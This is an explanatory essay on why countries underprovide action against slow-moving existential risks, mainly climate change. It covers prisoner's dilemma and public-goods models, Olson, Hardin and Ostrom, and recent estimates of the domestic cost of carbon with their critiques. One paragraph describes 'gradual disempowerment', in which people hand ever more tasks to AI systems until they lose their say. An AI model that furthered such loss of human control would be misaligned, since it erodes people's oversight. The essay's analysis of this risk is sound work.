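# Collective action on slow-moving existential risks, and whether the prisoner's dilemma explains inaction

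## Slow-moving existential risks and the prisoner's dilemma

Some threats to humanity's future build up over decades, with very many people each contributing a little and most of the harm falling later and on others. Climate change is the best-studied example. Governments and the public have responded to such threats more weakly than the danger seems to warrant. The usual explanation, from game theory, is that each actor faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all acted to reduce the danger, but each does better by leaving that to the others. If this is right, the obvious remedy is a treaty that penalizes countries for not doing their share. If the main obstacle is something else, such as a fight inside each country over who loses, such a treaty may do little.

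### Existential and slow-moving risks

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what is now the standard definition of an existential risk, a risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to that second half in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that nobody can identify a threat to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. Bostrom's later list of existential catastrophes includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore count as a catastrophe. Cremer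 and Kemp would rather study extinction separately, since extinction is bad on most moral views.

Mixing up the two halves also causes plain errors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting this as the chance of extinction. The economist Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian government, also gave Ord's figure as the chance of human extinction in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

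Bostrom also called the reduction of existential risk a global public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, because nobody can shut them out. Extinction threatens everyone, so whoever makes it less likely does so for every country, including those that spent nothing, and for later generations, who could not have paid. Bostrom worried that markets undersupply such goods. Leigh's lecture cites the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model the answer is at least 1 per cent of national income a year even if future generations count for nothing, and in his baseline version for purely selfish people it is above 8 per cent. But Jones's calculation is for a society that decides as one, so it leaves open what any single member would choose to spend.

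A slow-moving existential risk builds up over decades from many small contributions and does most of its harm long after people make them. Many other existential risks are sudden, such as nuclear war, which could start within hours on the orders of a few people. With a slow-moving risk, no single contributor could end the danger by stopping, and each contribution is too small for anyone to trace a particular injury back to it. The people who pay for prevention are mostly not the people it protects. Leigh describes the benefits of reducing existential risk as "delayed and diffuse" and the costs as "immediate and concentrated". He was talking about extinction risks in general, but the description fits the slow ones best.

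Climate change is the clearest case. Power stations, cars, furnaces and cattle in every country add carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the air, and the resulting warming lasts for centuries and affects people everywhere. Nearly all measurements of how people and governments behave towards slow-moving risks come from studies of climate change.

Drug-resistant disease has a similar structure. Each course of antibiotics helps a patient now but slightly favours resistant microbes, so the drug works a little less well for someone else later. The programme for *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, a World Health Summit session in Berlin in October 2026, describes resistance as "threatening modern medicine's safety net". That threat is grave but falls far short of extinction.

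The gradual loss of human control to AI systems is the newest candidate and the hardest to measure. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose profiles of world problems include *Is climate change the greatest threat facing humanity today?*, lists "gradual disempowerment" separately from loss of control. In the gradual version, firms, ministries and individuals hand over one task after another because AI systems do the work faster or more cheaply. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they could leave people with little say over the economy or the state, without any machine seizing power. This would be existential only if people could never regain that say, which is speculative. The incentives are less speculative. Leigh points out that developers have strong reasons to add capability, which brings profit or strategic advantage, and weaker reasons to invest in safeguards, whose benefits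 spill over to rivals and future generations.

Experts disagree about whether even climate change is an existential risk. The Lancet Commission on 21st-century global threats to health presented its findings in October 2026 after three years of work, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Is The World Ending?* The commission identified 17 threats. According to the science writer Julian Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, it concluded that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI could wipe out humanity before 2100, while climate breakdown becomes a real extinction risk only in the centuries after that. Common Dreams reported in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) that even the two nearer dangers are unlikely. Ord also estimated a low risk from climate change, about one in a thousand over the next hundred years.

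The main reason to distrust low figures is uncertainty about the climate itself. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, estimates around 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, but thinks those policies could also lead to 4°C. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon the land and oceans will keep absorbing, or how strongly clouds, water vapour and ice will amplify the warming. Warming of 4°C by 2100 would not in itself cause extinction. But Cremer and Kemp think "Is this an existential risk?" is the wrong question to ask about the climate, because adding up the predicted impacts to see whether they would kill everyone ignores how disasters interact with one another and with fragile societies. They would ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and through what plausible paths. That seems the better question, although it is much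 harder to answer with a number.

The dispute matters less for collective action than one might expect, because a country has a reason to leave the cost to others whether the worst outcome is extinction or an enormous loss short of it. The dispute does bear on how much a country stands to gain by acting, and a catastrophe that begins abruptly at some level of warming can turn the situation into a different game.

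### The two-player game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that worked on military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

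Two countries, A and B, face the same structure when each must decide whether to cut its emissions. Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it 3 units of money and prevents damage worth 2 units to each country. In the table below, A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not cut | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both cut, each gains 2 from its own cut and 2 from the other's but loses 3 by cutting, for a net gain of 1. If only A cuts, A gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1, while B gains 2 without cutting.

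If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. Not cutting is better in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cut.

That result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing only its own choice. A country that cut alone would drop from 0 to −1. The better result, in which both cut, is not an equilibrium, because either country could move from 1 to 2 by stopping.

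The reduced damage in this example is a public good, since B benefits from A's cut whether or not B makes one. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, and it happens in the two cells where only one country cuts. It does not happen in the cell where the game ends up, because neither country cuts there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that the same incentives can stop people from producing the good at all, which leaves a free rider problem without any free riding. The entry also distinguishes contributions that use up one's own resources from those that consist in holding back. Climate policy needs both, such as building new power lines and leaving coal unburnt.

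The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, not on the exact payoffs. Each player does best by defecting (here, not cutting) while the other cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. The two players' payoffs need not be equal, so a rich country and a poor one can be in this dilemma. The players need not be selfish either. A payoff stands for whatever the player cares about, so two governments devoted to different good causes could face the same dilemma.

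In a prisoner's dilemma, neither player is waiting for the other to go first, although people often describe it that way. Each has a dominant strategy, so its best choice is the same whatever the other does, and it needs to know only its own payoffs. A player who would cut if others did has a different ranking and prefers mutual cooperation to free riding. The Stanford entry on the game shows that one ordinary free rider is enough to stop such a player from cooperating. If B would match A's cut but knows that A's dominant strategy is not to cut, B will not cut either. The two countries look the same from outside, but a guarantee that the other would cut would change only B's choice.

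All this holds for a game played once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that repetition changes the problem. He described a strategy, later called GRIM, of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Suppose both countries follow it, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. Steady cooperation is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while a country that defects gets 2 once and 0 from then on. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means at least an even chance of another round. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, though, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Repetition also makes the game harder to test, since both cooperation and its absence are now compatible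 with it.

### What it would take for the game to explain inaction

The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue in *Prisoner’s Dilemma doesn’t explain much* that explaining an event by the game is a causal claim. It means that the payoffs, together with the players' beliefs and rationality, brought the outcome about, and that other payoffs would have led to another outcome. Showing that the facts are consistent with the game is not enough. The facts of the First World War are presumably consistent with the law of gravity, they remark, but gravity does not explain them. On this account, weak climate policy could resemble a prisoner's dilemma without being explained by one.

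Northcott and Alexandrova's main example is the most famous application of the prisoner's dilemma to real events. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that the informal truces between enemy trenches in the First World War were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which soldiers cooperated because they would face the same opponents again. Much of the history fits, but Northcott and Alexandrova returned to Axelrod's source, the historian Tony Ashworth, and found a great deal that does not. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the prisoner's dilemma does not explain why. Axelrod's theory implied that soldiers would not break truces and that any retaliation would be equal, but soldiers often broke them, and the other side typically hit back about three times as hard. Ashworth better explained where truces arose. They were overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose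 attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite units.

This single case concerns cooperation between soldiers, so it does not refute the use of the game for emissions. But it shows that the prisoner's dilemma can explain why the world does too little about a slow-moving risk only if the real payoffs have the game's structure, the actors respond to those payoffs, and no rival explanation fits the facts equally well.

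The existence of a public good does not establish a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether a country's own share of the benefit from its cut is smaller than the cost, which has to be measured. In the table, a cut costs 3 and brings the country that makes it 2. If every cut instead brought each country 4, the dilemma would disappear. Cutting alone would yield 1, which beats 0, and cutting alongside the other country would yield 5, which beats the 4 from free riding. Both countries would cut without a treaty, even though each would still benefit from the other's cuts. Northcott and Alexandrova report that payoffs outside the laboratory rarely seem to match the game, often because the players value the same outcome differently.

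We also cannot infer a government's payoffs from its behaviour. If we treated failure to cut emissions as proof that a government prefers not to cut, the prisoner's dilemma would fit every possible failure without explaining any of them.

Even if the payoffs fit a prisoner's dilemma, they explain inaction only if they influence the people who decide. This is a particular difficulty with countries, because ministers and legislators make the decisions, and what they stand to gain or lose may have little to do with the national total of costs and avoided damage. Northcott and Alexandrova leave open how explanations of this type extend to players who are not individual people, though they see no reason in principle why they could not. A defender of the game can reasonably reply that governments need only behave roughly as if they weighed national costs and benefits. But then they should behave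 this way in cases other than inaction too. Countries with more to gain from their own cuts should cut more, and policies should change when the payoffs change.

Ruling out rival explanations is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet, because so many things could produce inaction. A coordination game, in which each player would cooperate if enough others did, can end with nobody cooperating. Inaction can also occur without any strategic problem, if living people do not care much about those not yet born. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) favour a third explanation, distributive conflict, the struggle inside a country between those who would gain and those who would lose from a policy. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the free-riding model weak relative to its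 influence.

All of these accounts predict inaction, so inaction alone cannot show which is right. They differ on what would end it. If the prisoner's dilemma holds governments back, their efforts should grow when a treaty penalizes free riding and stay small without one, whichever party is in power. If distributive conflict holds them back, their efforts should grow as the industries that stand to lose become politically weaker, whatever other countries do.

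## Free riding among many players

Nearly two hundred governments and billions of people contribute to climate change, while the simplest game has only two countries. With more players, each is still tempted to hold back, but doing so harms the group more because each unit of withheld effort deprives more people. Having many players also raises questions that don't arise with two, such as whether a few can usefully act without the rest and whether a large group does worse than a small one.

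### A game with ten players

Suppose N players can each provide units of effort, such as tonnes of emissions avoided. A unit costs its provider c and gives every player, including the provider, a benefit of b. The players are in a prisoner's dilemma when b < c < bN, because a unit costs its provider more than the provider gets back but less than it is worth to the whole group.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment based on this game. In its basic part, ten players could each buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 apiece, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten. A €0.10 chip therefore returned €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer. The full experiment added more expensive chips and a catastrophe, but the basic part works as a game on its own.

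If all ten players buy all their chips, the group has 100 chips. Each player spends €1 and receives €5, a net gain of €4. If one player buys nothing while the others buy all theirs, the group has 90 chips and everyone receives €4.50. The free rider keeps the full €4.50, while the other nine have a net gain of €3.50 each. If only one player buys all their chips, that player spends €1 and receives €0.50, a net loss of €0.50, while the other nine receive €0.50 each without spending anything.

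The table gives one player's result for different numbers of contributors among the other nine. To contribute here means to buy all ten chips.

| Others who contribute | Result if the player contributes | Result if the player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −€0.50 | €0 |
| 1 | €0 | €0.50 |
| 2 | €0.50 | €1.00 |
| 5 | €2.00 | €2.50 |
| 9 | €4.00 | €4.50 |

Holding back is better by €0.50 in every row. Let q be the number of chips the player buys and Q the number the other nine buy. The player's result is b(Q + q) − cq, which equals bQ − (c − b)q. The player can't control bQ, the benefit from other people's chips, and loses c − b, or five cents, on each chip they buy, so the best number to buy is zero. If all ten players reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of €4.

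Some players can gain by contributing together even if the others don't. If three players agree to buy all their chips and the other seven buy none, each of the three nets €0.50, compared with zero if nobody paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point in general terms and adds that such a subgroup has its own collective action problem. Any one of the three could drop out and get €1 instead of €0.50. The three also have no good way to punish the seven. In a trade between two people, if one tries to take without giving, the other can refuse to trade. Here the three could stop buying chips, which would cost each free rider €1.50, but they would also lose their own €0.50.

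### How a free rider responds to others

A player gains €0.50 by holding back in every row of the table, and so ignores what the others do, as in the two-player game. If governments played exactly this game, and only once, there would be no reciprocity. No country would cut its emissions in return for cuts elsewhere, or stop cutting because others had stopped.

Aklin and Mildenberger, who blame distributive conflict for weak climate policy, argued that free-riding models imply that governments reciprocate each other's policies and that they do nothing unless a formal agreement limits free riding. They found support for neither implication. In their reply, *Comment* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg object that standard models of collective action do not imply either of these, so the tests cannot show whether free riding explains climate politics. The table supports them on reciprocity. It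 seems to contradict them on inaction, since its self-interested players buy nothing, but it assumes that the hundredth chip is worth as much as the first.

Each additional contribution often brings less benefit than the last. If each further degree of warming does more harm than the one before, the first cuts in emissions prevent the most damaging warming, and later cuts are worth less. Suppose that each of the first 20 chips the group buys pays every player €0.15, that each later chip pays €0.05, and that a chip still costs €0.10. A player who expects the others to buy none will buy all ten, since each chip returns more than it costs. A player who expects the others to buy 15 will buy five, and one who expects them to buy 20 or more will buy none. The group ends up with 20 chips, though the split among players can vary. All ten players would be better off if everyone bought ten chips.

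Strictly speaking, this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a player's best choice now depends on what the others do. It is still free riding, but it leads to some effort even without a treaty. Each player does less when others do more, and more when others do less. According to Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, formal models of climate policy often assume that countries respond this way, and typically do not derive it. The assumption is therefore worth checking against what countries do.

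More effort by others never gives a free rider a reason to do more, whether the benefits are constant or diminishing. If governments do increase their efforts when others do, there must be another explanation. It could be a treaty, a sense of fairness, or a common cause, such as cheaper solar panels, that leads many countries to act at once.

### Why large groups do less

The best-known argument about group size comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common good unless someone forces them to or offers each of them a separate reward for helping, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it together, just as individuals act on their own interests, but Olson argued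 that these two ideas contradict each other.

By his test, one member of a group has reason to provide the good alone if that member's share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit. Suppose a flood barrier would cost €20 million and be worth €100 million to the landowners behind it. A landowner who would get more than a fifth of the benefit gains by paying for the whole barrier, even if nobody else contributes. With ten equal landowners, each would get only a tenth, or €10 million, so none will build it alone.

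Even then, the barrier will be lower than is best for the group. The landowner who pays will raise it only until the next metre costs as much as their own share of its benefit, but the group would gain from building until the next metre cost as much as its total benefit to all members. The smaller the largest member's share, the sooner building stops. Olson concluded for this reason that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

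The number of players affects whether it pays to buy chips. Suppose a chip still costs €0.10 and is still worth €0.50 in total, but the players divide the €0.50 equally. With four players, each gets 12.5 cents per chip, so everyone buys all ten without any agreement. With five, each gets exactly the price of the chip. With six or more, it no longer pays to buy, and the players face the dilemma. Olson (2008), in *Collective action*, gives the example of a group with a million identical members, each of whom gets a millionth of the benefit. Members of so large a group do not even bargain with one another, because one person's refusal to help does not noticeably change anyone else's incentives.

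The argument depends on each member's share shrinking as the group grows. If every chip pays each player €0.05 regardless of group size, adding players does not change the five-cent loss on a chip and only increases what the group loses by failing to cooperate. Climate change is closer to the case in which shares shrink, at least for countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the world however many countries there are, so if a country split in two, each half would bear only part of the damage the whole country used to bear and would have less reason to cut emissions.

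Unequal groups do better at providing a collective good than equal ones of the same size, because they are more likely to include a member with a large share of the benefit. But that member contributes more than its share. Once it has provided as much as it wants, the smaller members have more than they would have provided for themselves, so they add nothing. The large member cannot easily threaten to do less, since it would suffer most. Olson called this a tendency for the great to be victims of "exploitation" by the small, and suggested that it could help explain why large countries carry disproportionate shares of the burden in the United Nations and NATO.

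Countries are an awkward case for this theory because there are nearly two hundred of them, but a handful account for much of the world's economy and emissions. Under the theory, the largest countries might do something in their own interest, though less than the world needs, and small countries would do next to nothing. Billions of individuals would take almost no voluntary action.

Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person helped. Trade unions often made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in the United States deducted dues from the rebates that farmers earned through cooperatives, and doctors' associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance. Governments compel people to pay taxes. Olson's theory allowed that altruists might act together without such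 incentives, but he thought the possibility "usually of no practical importance". Later evidence has counted against this claim more than any other part of his theory.

### The open pasture

Three years after that book, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the same logic famous with a story about cattle. A pasture is open to all, and each herdsman keeps as many animals on it as he can. For centuries this may do no harm, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals low. Once the pasture is full, each herdsman still gains by adding another animal, because he keeps all the proceeds from selling it while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. So they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin argued that the logic of the commons makes this outcome inevitable.

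The Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd had already given much the same explanation in 1832 for why the cattle on English commons were so "puny and stunted" and the land so bare, according to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*.

Keeping an animal off the pasture is equivalent to buying a chip. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner €100 but thins the grass, which costs each of the ten herders, including the owner, €50. The owner gains €50 overall, and the other nine lose €450 in total. The proportions are the same as in the ten-player game.

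A pasture differs from a public good because the grass one cow eats is gone for the others, whereas one person's enjoyment of a stable climate takes nothing from anyone else's. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) used the term common-pool resource for things that people use up and that are hard to keep people away from, and she counted the global atmosphere among them. Climate change fits both descriptions, since emissions use up the atmosphere's limited room for carbon dioxide and cutting them provides a public good. The temptation to leave the effort to others is the same either way.

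In Hardin's thought experiment, herders share a pasture without rules or agreements. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the published version of her lecture, Ostrom argues that scholars and policymakers accepted the story because it matched the prediction of the prisoner's dilemma, and that many of them concluded that only a government could save such a resource. But herders can talk to one another, unlike the prisoners in the dilemma, whom prosecutors deliberately keep apart.

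### Commons that people manage themselves

Ostrom noted that people came to call Olson's argument the "zero contribution thesis". To test such pessimism, she and her colleagues read more than 500 studies of shared resources, looking for those that recorded the users, their rules and the condition of the resource. They found 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation.

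Scholars had picked these cases as worth writing up, so the cases are a poor guide to how often users succeed. Better evidence comes from Nepal, where researchers collected data on 229 irrigation systems. After allowing for environmental differences, Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run systems were in better repair than government-run ones, got more water to the farmers at the far end and produced more crops. The larger data set confirmed that farmer-run systems did better.

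Ostrom first tried to find the particular rules that made for success and gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. The studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how much people could take, when or where. What the lasting systems had in common was more general, and later researchers refined her list of these features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
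- The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Monitors who are users, or who answer to the users, watch both what people take and the state of the resource.
- Penalties start very low and rise for those who keep breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
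- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, there are several layers of organisation, from the local upwards.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies that had assessed these features, and two-thirds of them confirmed that lasting systems had most of the features and failed ones did not. Ostrom thought some of the dissenting studies had read the list too rigidly. Users in her own cases never followed the GRIM strategy of punishing one defection by defecting forever, although many theorists had relied on it to explain cooperation in repeated games. The penalties that worked were mild at first and let offenders return to cooperating.

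Field studies cannot easily separate one influence from another, so she also ran experiments. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return fell as the group overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. At the Nash equilibrium they would put in 64, and without communication they put in even more. When they could meet face to face between rounds, their earnings rose substantially, although the theory predicted no change because their promises were not binding.

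In another version, players could pay a fee to fine someone else. A self-interested player would never do so, because they would bear the fee alone while everyone benefited from the better behaviour it brought about. Yet players fined each other so often that the cost used up much of what they gained. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

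Experiments with villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests gave similar results. In five villages the participants could talk to one another. In five others the experimenters limited the time people could spend harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. People under the imposed rule harvested more than those who could talk.

The reasoning behind the prisoner's dilemma is still valid. Ostrom found that its predictions held fairly well when people did not know one another and could not communicate, and she stressed that many real groups had tried to organise and failed. Successful groups manage partly by changing the payoffs. In the game with ten players, a fine of more than five cents for each chip a player failed to buy would make buying all ten chips the best choice. But someone has to monitor and fine the players, which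 is itself a public good, so self-interested players would be expected not to provide it. People do this work anyway, which is strong evidence against assuming that every group of rational individuals does nothing.

It is weaker evidence about the atmosphere. Unlike the isolated prisoners, negotiators can communicate, as Barrett and Dannenberg remark, and countries can track much of what others emit. But everyone on earth uses the atmosphere, so there are no outsiders to exclude, and there is no government above the countries to back up the rules they make. Local users also tend to live with the consequences of their actions. A Nepali farmer who takes too much water harms neighbours who will notice that season and will be at the next annual meeting, while much of the harm from this year's emissions will fall on people in other countries decades from now.

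## What acting alone is worth to a country

The ten-player game is a dilemma only while a chip costs more than the €0.05 it returns to its buyer and less than the €0.50 it returns to the group. Cutting emissions is likewise a dilemma only within a range of costs. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and the domestic cost of carbon is the part of that damage that falls on one country. The marginal abatement cost is what it costs to avoid one more tonne. Suppose the social cost is $200 a tonne and the emitting country's domestic cost is $30. That country gains from any measure that costs less than $30 a tonne, even if no other country acts. A measure that costs $300 a tonne is not worth taking even for the world as a whole. The dilemma exists only when the marginal abatement cost is between $30 and $200, where a country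 does better by holding back but all countries would do better if all acted.

Whether free riding can explain a country's weak climate policy depends on how much of the climate damage falls on that country and how many of its possible emissions cuts are cheap.

### What a tonne costs the country that emits it

Economists used to estimate that the domestic cost of carbon was so low that a country acting alone had little reason to cut its emissions. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) argue that for large economies the cost is about ten times higher than those earlier estimates.

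They start with a simple model. A region's well-being is its output at the current level of warming, Yᵢ(T), minus what it spends on decarbonising a fraction Dᵢ of its economy. Total emissions E determine the warming through a function S, so T = S(E). The region chooses Dᵢ and takes everyone else's emissions as fixed. It does best where

−Yᵢ′(T) · S′(E) = Cᵢ′(Dᵢ)

A region acting alone compares its domestic cost of carbon with its marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions. The domestic cost of carbon is the output the region loses per degree of warming, multiplied by the warming that one more unit of emissions causes. A planner acting for the whole world would use the sum of every region's losses instead of the region's own loss, and so would always decarbonise further.

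Bilal and Känzig measured the loss using natural ups and downs in the world's average temperature, from causes such as solar cycles and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They predicted each year's temperature from the two years before and treated the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures as a shock. They followed output per person in the United States and the European Union for ten years after each shock, using data from 1960 to 2019 and controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. In both economies, a 1°C shock lowered output per person by more than 10 per cent at the peak of its effect.

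They then fitted a standard growth model to these results, with heat reducing productivity. They used a climate model to estimate the warming that one extra tonne causes over time, and discounted future losses at 2 per cent a year. The domestic cost of carbon came to $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union.

Conventional studies use each country's own temperature instead. When Bilal and Känzig did the same, they got only $22 and $28. Their explanation is that droughts, storms and heatwaves follow global temperature, especially that of the oceans, much more closely than any one country's temperature. Conventional studies also remove whatever affects all countries in the same year, including the effect of global temperature that Bilal and Känzig wanted to measure.

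They compared these figures with an American cost curve from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. On that curve, some cuts in electricity and transport cost nothing, and costs then rise almost in a straight line to more than $240 a tonne for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Because the cuts would be spread over the years to 2050, Bilal and Känzig reduced the domestic costs of carbon to $182 for the United States and $174 for the European Union. At those values, the United States would benefit from decarbonising 86 per cent of its economy while acting alone, and the European Union 84 per cent. The European figure is rougher because they applied the American cost curve to Europe.

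*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates the damage to the whole world by the same method. Their 2025 paper gives the result as $1,367 a tonne, and a January 2026 revision of the 2024 paper puts it at more than $1,200. Using local temperatures gives a world figure of $149. The table's row for a country that bears 1 per cent of the world's damage shows the world figures divided by 100.

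| | Global temperature | Local temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the world, per tonne | $1,367 | $149 |
| Damage to the United States | $226 | $22 |
| Damage to the European Union | $216 | $28 |
| Damage to a country bearing 1 per cent | about $14 | about $1.50 |
| Decarbonisation that pays the United States alone | 86% | 30% |
| Decarbonisation that pays the European Union alone | 84% | 32% |

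On these figures, the United States bears about a sixth of the world's climate damage, and most countries bear much closer to 1 per cent. A country with a 1 per cent share loses only about $14 from each tonne it emits, so it has little reason to act alone. If it faced the same cost curve, it would decarbonise about 27 per cent of its economy, four points more than the 23 per cent that would pay for itself even if climate damage were ignored. For the world as a whole, every measure on the curve would be worth taking, because a tonne does $1,367 of damage, far more than even the most expensive measure costs per tonne.

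The higher estimates nearly remove the dilemma for the two large economies and make it worse for small ones. Bilal and Känzig accept that smaller countries may not gain by acting alone and that international coordination still matters.

### Doubts about the damage estimates

If the world warms by a further 2°C between 2024 and 2100, Bilal and Känzig's model projects that output in both economies in 2100 will be about half what it would have been without that warming. They also calculate that world output per person would already be more than 20 per cent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed this loss because it grew in small steps that ordinary economic fluctuations hid.

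*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published formulas for climate damage against how countries' economies performed between 2011 and 2019. It used each formula to adjust the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, which leave out climate shocks, and compared the results with actual output. The best formula cut the average error by about 0.4 percentage points, from 6.25 per cent of output per person. Bilal and Känzig's formula raised the error by a quarter of a point. It also implied shrinking or stagnant economies in countries that had grown, and Canada, Japan and Egypt were among the poor fits.

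The Fund's forecasts tend to be too optimistic, which favours any formula that predicts losses everywhere. Bilal and Känzig's formula did badly even with this advantage, which counts against it, although it did improve the forecasts of total growth over five years. The world warmed by only about 0.2°C in the period, and Emmerling and colleagues say their test cannot settle how large the damage will be in the long run.

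Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that nobody can reliably estimate the damage from historical data. The effect of temperature on an economy differs between countries and changes as they grow richer, and there are too few data to estimate all that variation. In a public summary of the paper, Curtin also objects that Bilal and Känzig's method assumes a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño has the same effect as the same amount from greenhouse gases. But El Niño also shifts rainfall and winds around the world, and those changes, rather than the warmth, may cause its damage.

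The two teams disagree about how much this matters. Bilal and Känzig's 2026 revision, which came out before the criticism, reports similar results when it leaves out El Niño years and volcanic eruptions, and in several shorter periods. They also considered whether the economy could be affecting temperature. A weaker economy emits less, which cools the planet slightly, so this effect would make them underestimate the damage. Curtin and Burgess reran the analysis and found that the main estimates, which use data since 1960, were sensitive to El Niño and to the choice of controls. The results from data starting in 1860 held up better, but those data leave out many of the countries most exposed to the climate.

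The political scientist Pielke also objects, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, that the $1,200 figure disappears when local temperatures replace the global average. The El Niño problem is more serious than this objection, which is weak because Bilal and Känzig reported the result themselves and offer a reason for it.

Bilal and Känzig's own range of uncertainty makes the case for acting alone less secure than their main figures suggest. They put the average cost of American decarbonisation measures at $80 a tonne, well below their main estimate of the domestic cost of carbon, $226. But their 95 per cent confidence interval for the world figure runs from $399 to $2,015. If the United States bears a sixth of the damage, the bottom of that interval implies a domestic cost of about $66, so the average measure would cost the country more than it saved. Many cheaper measures would still be worthwhile,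 but at the conventional domestic estimate of $22, only the cheapest would be.

These critics disagree with Bilal and Känzig mostly about measures that cost a large economy about $20 to $200 a tonne. None of them claims that emissions are harmless.

### Cheaper clean energy and cleaner air

A country can also escape the dilemma as cutting emissions becomes cheaper. If a measure costs less than the domestic cost of carbon, even a self-interested country will adopt it. On the American cost curve, measures that pay for themselves without counting any climate damage cover 23 per cent of the economy, so the case for them holds whether the domestic cost of carbon is $22 or $226. Commenting on Curtin and Burgess's paper, Garvin Jabusch similarly argues that investors should favour "no-regrets" choices based on costs they can observe.

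Falling prices can do more than higher damage estimates to make acting alone worthwhile for small countries. Solar power that is cheaper than coal power is worth buying whether a country bears a sixth of the world's climate damage or a thousandth of it. For measures that still cost extra, the price has to fall below the country's domestic cost. If that cost is $14 a tonne, a measure whose price drops from $60 to $20 a tonne is still in the dilemma. Falling prices can also bring new measures into the dilemma. If the price of removing carbon dioxide from the air fell from above the social cost to just below it, the world would gain by paying for it, but most countries acting alone would not.

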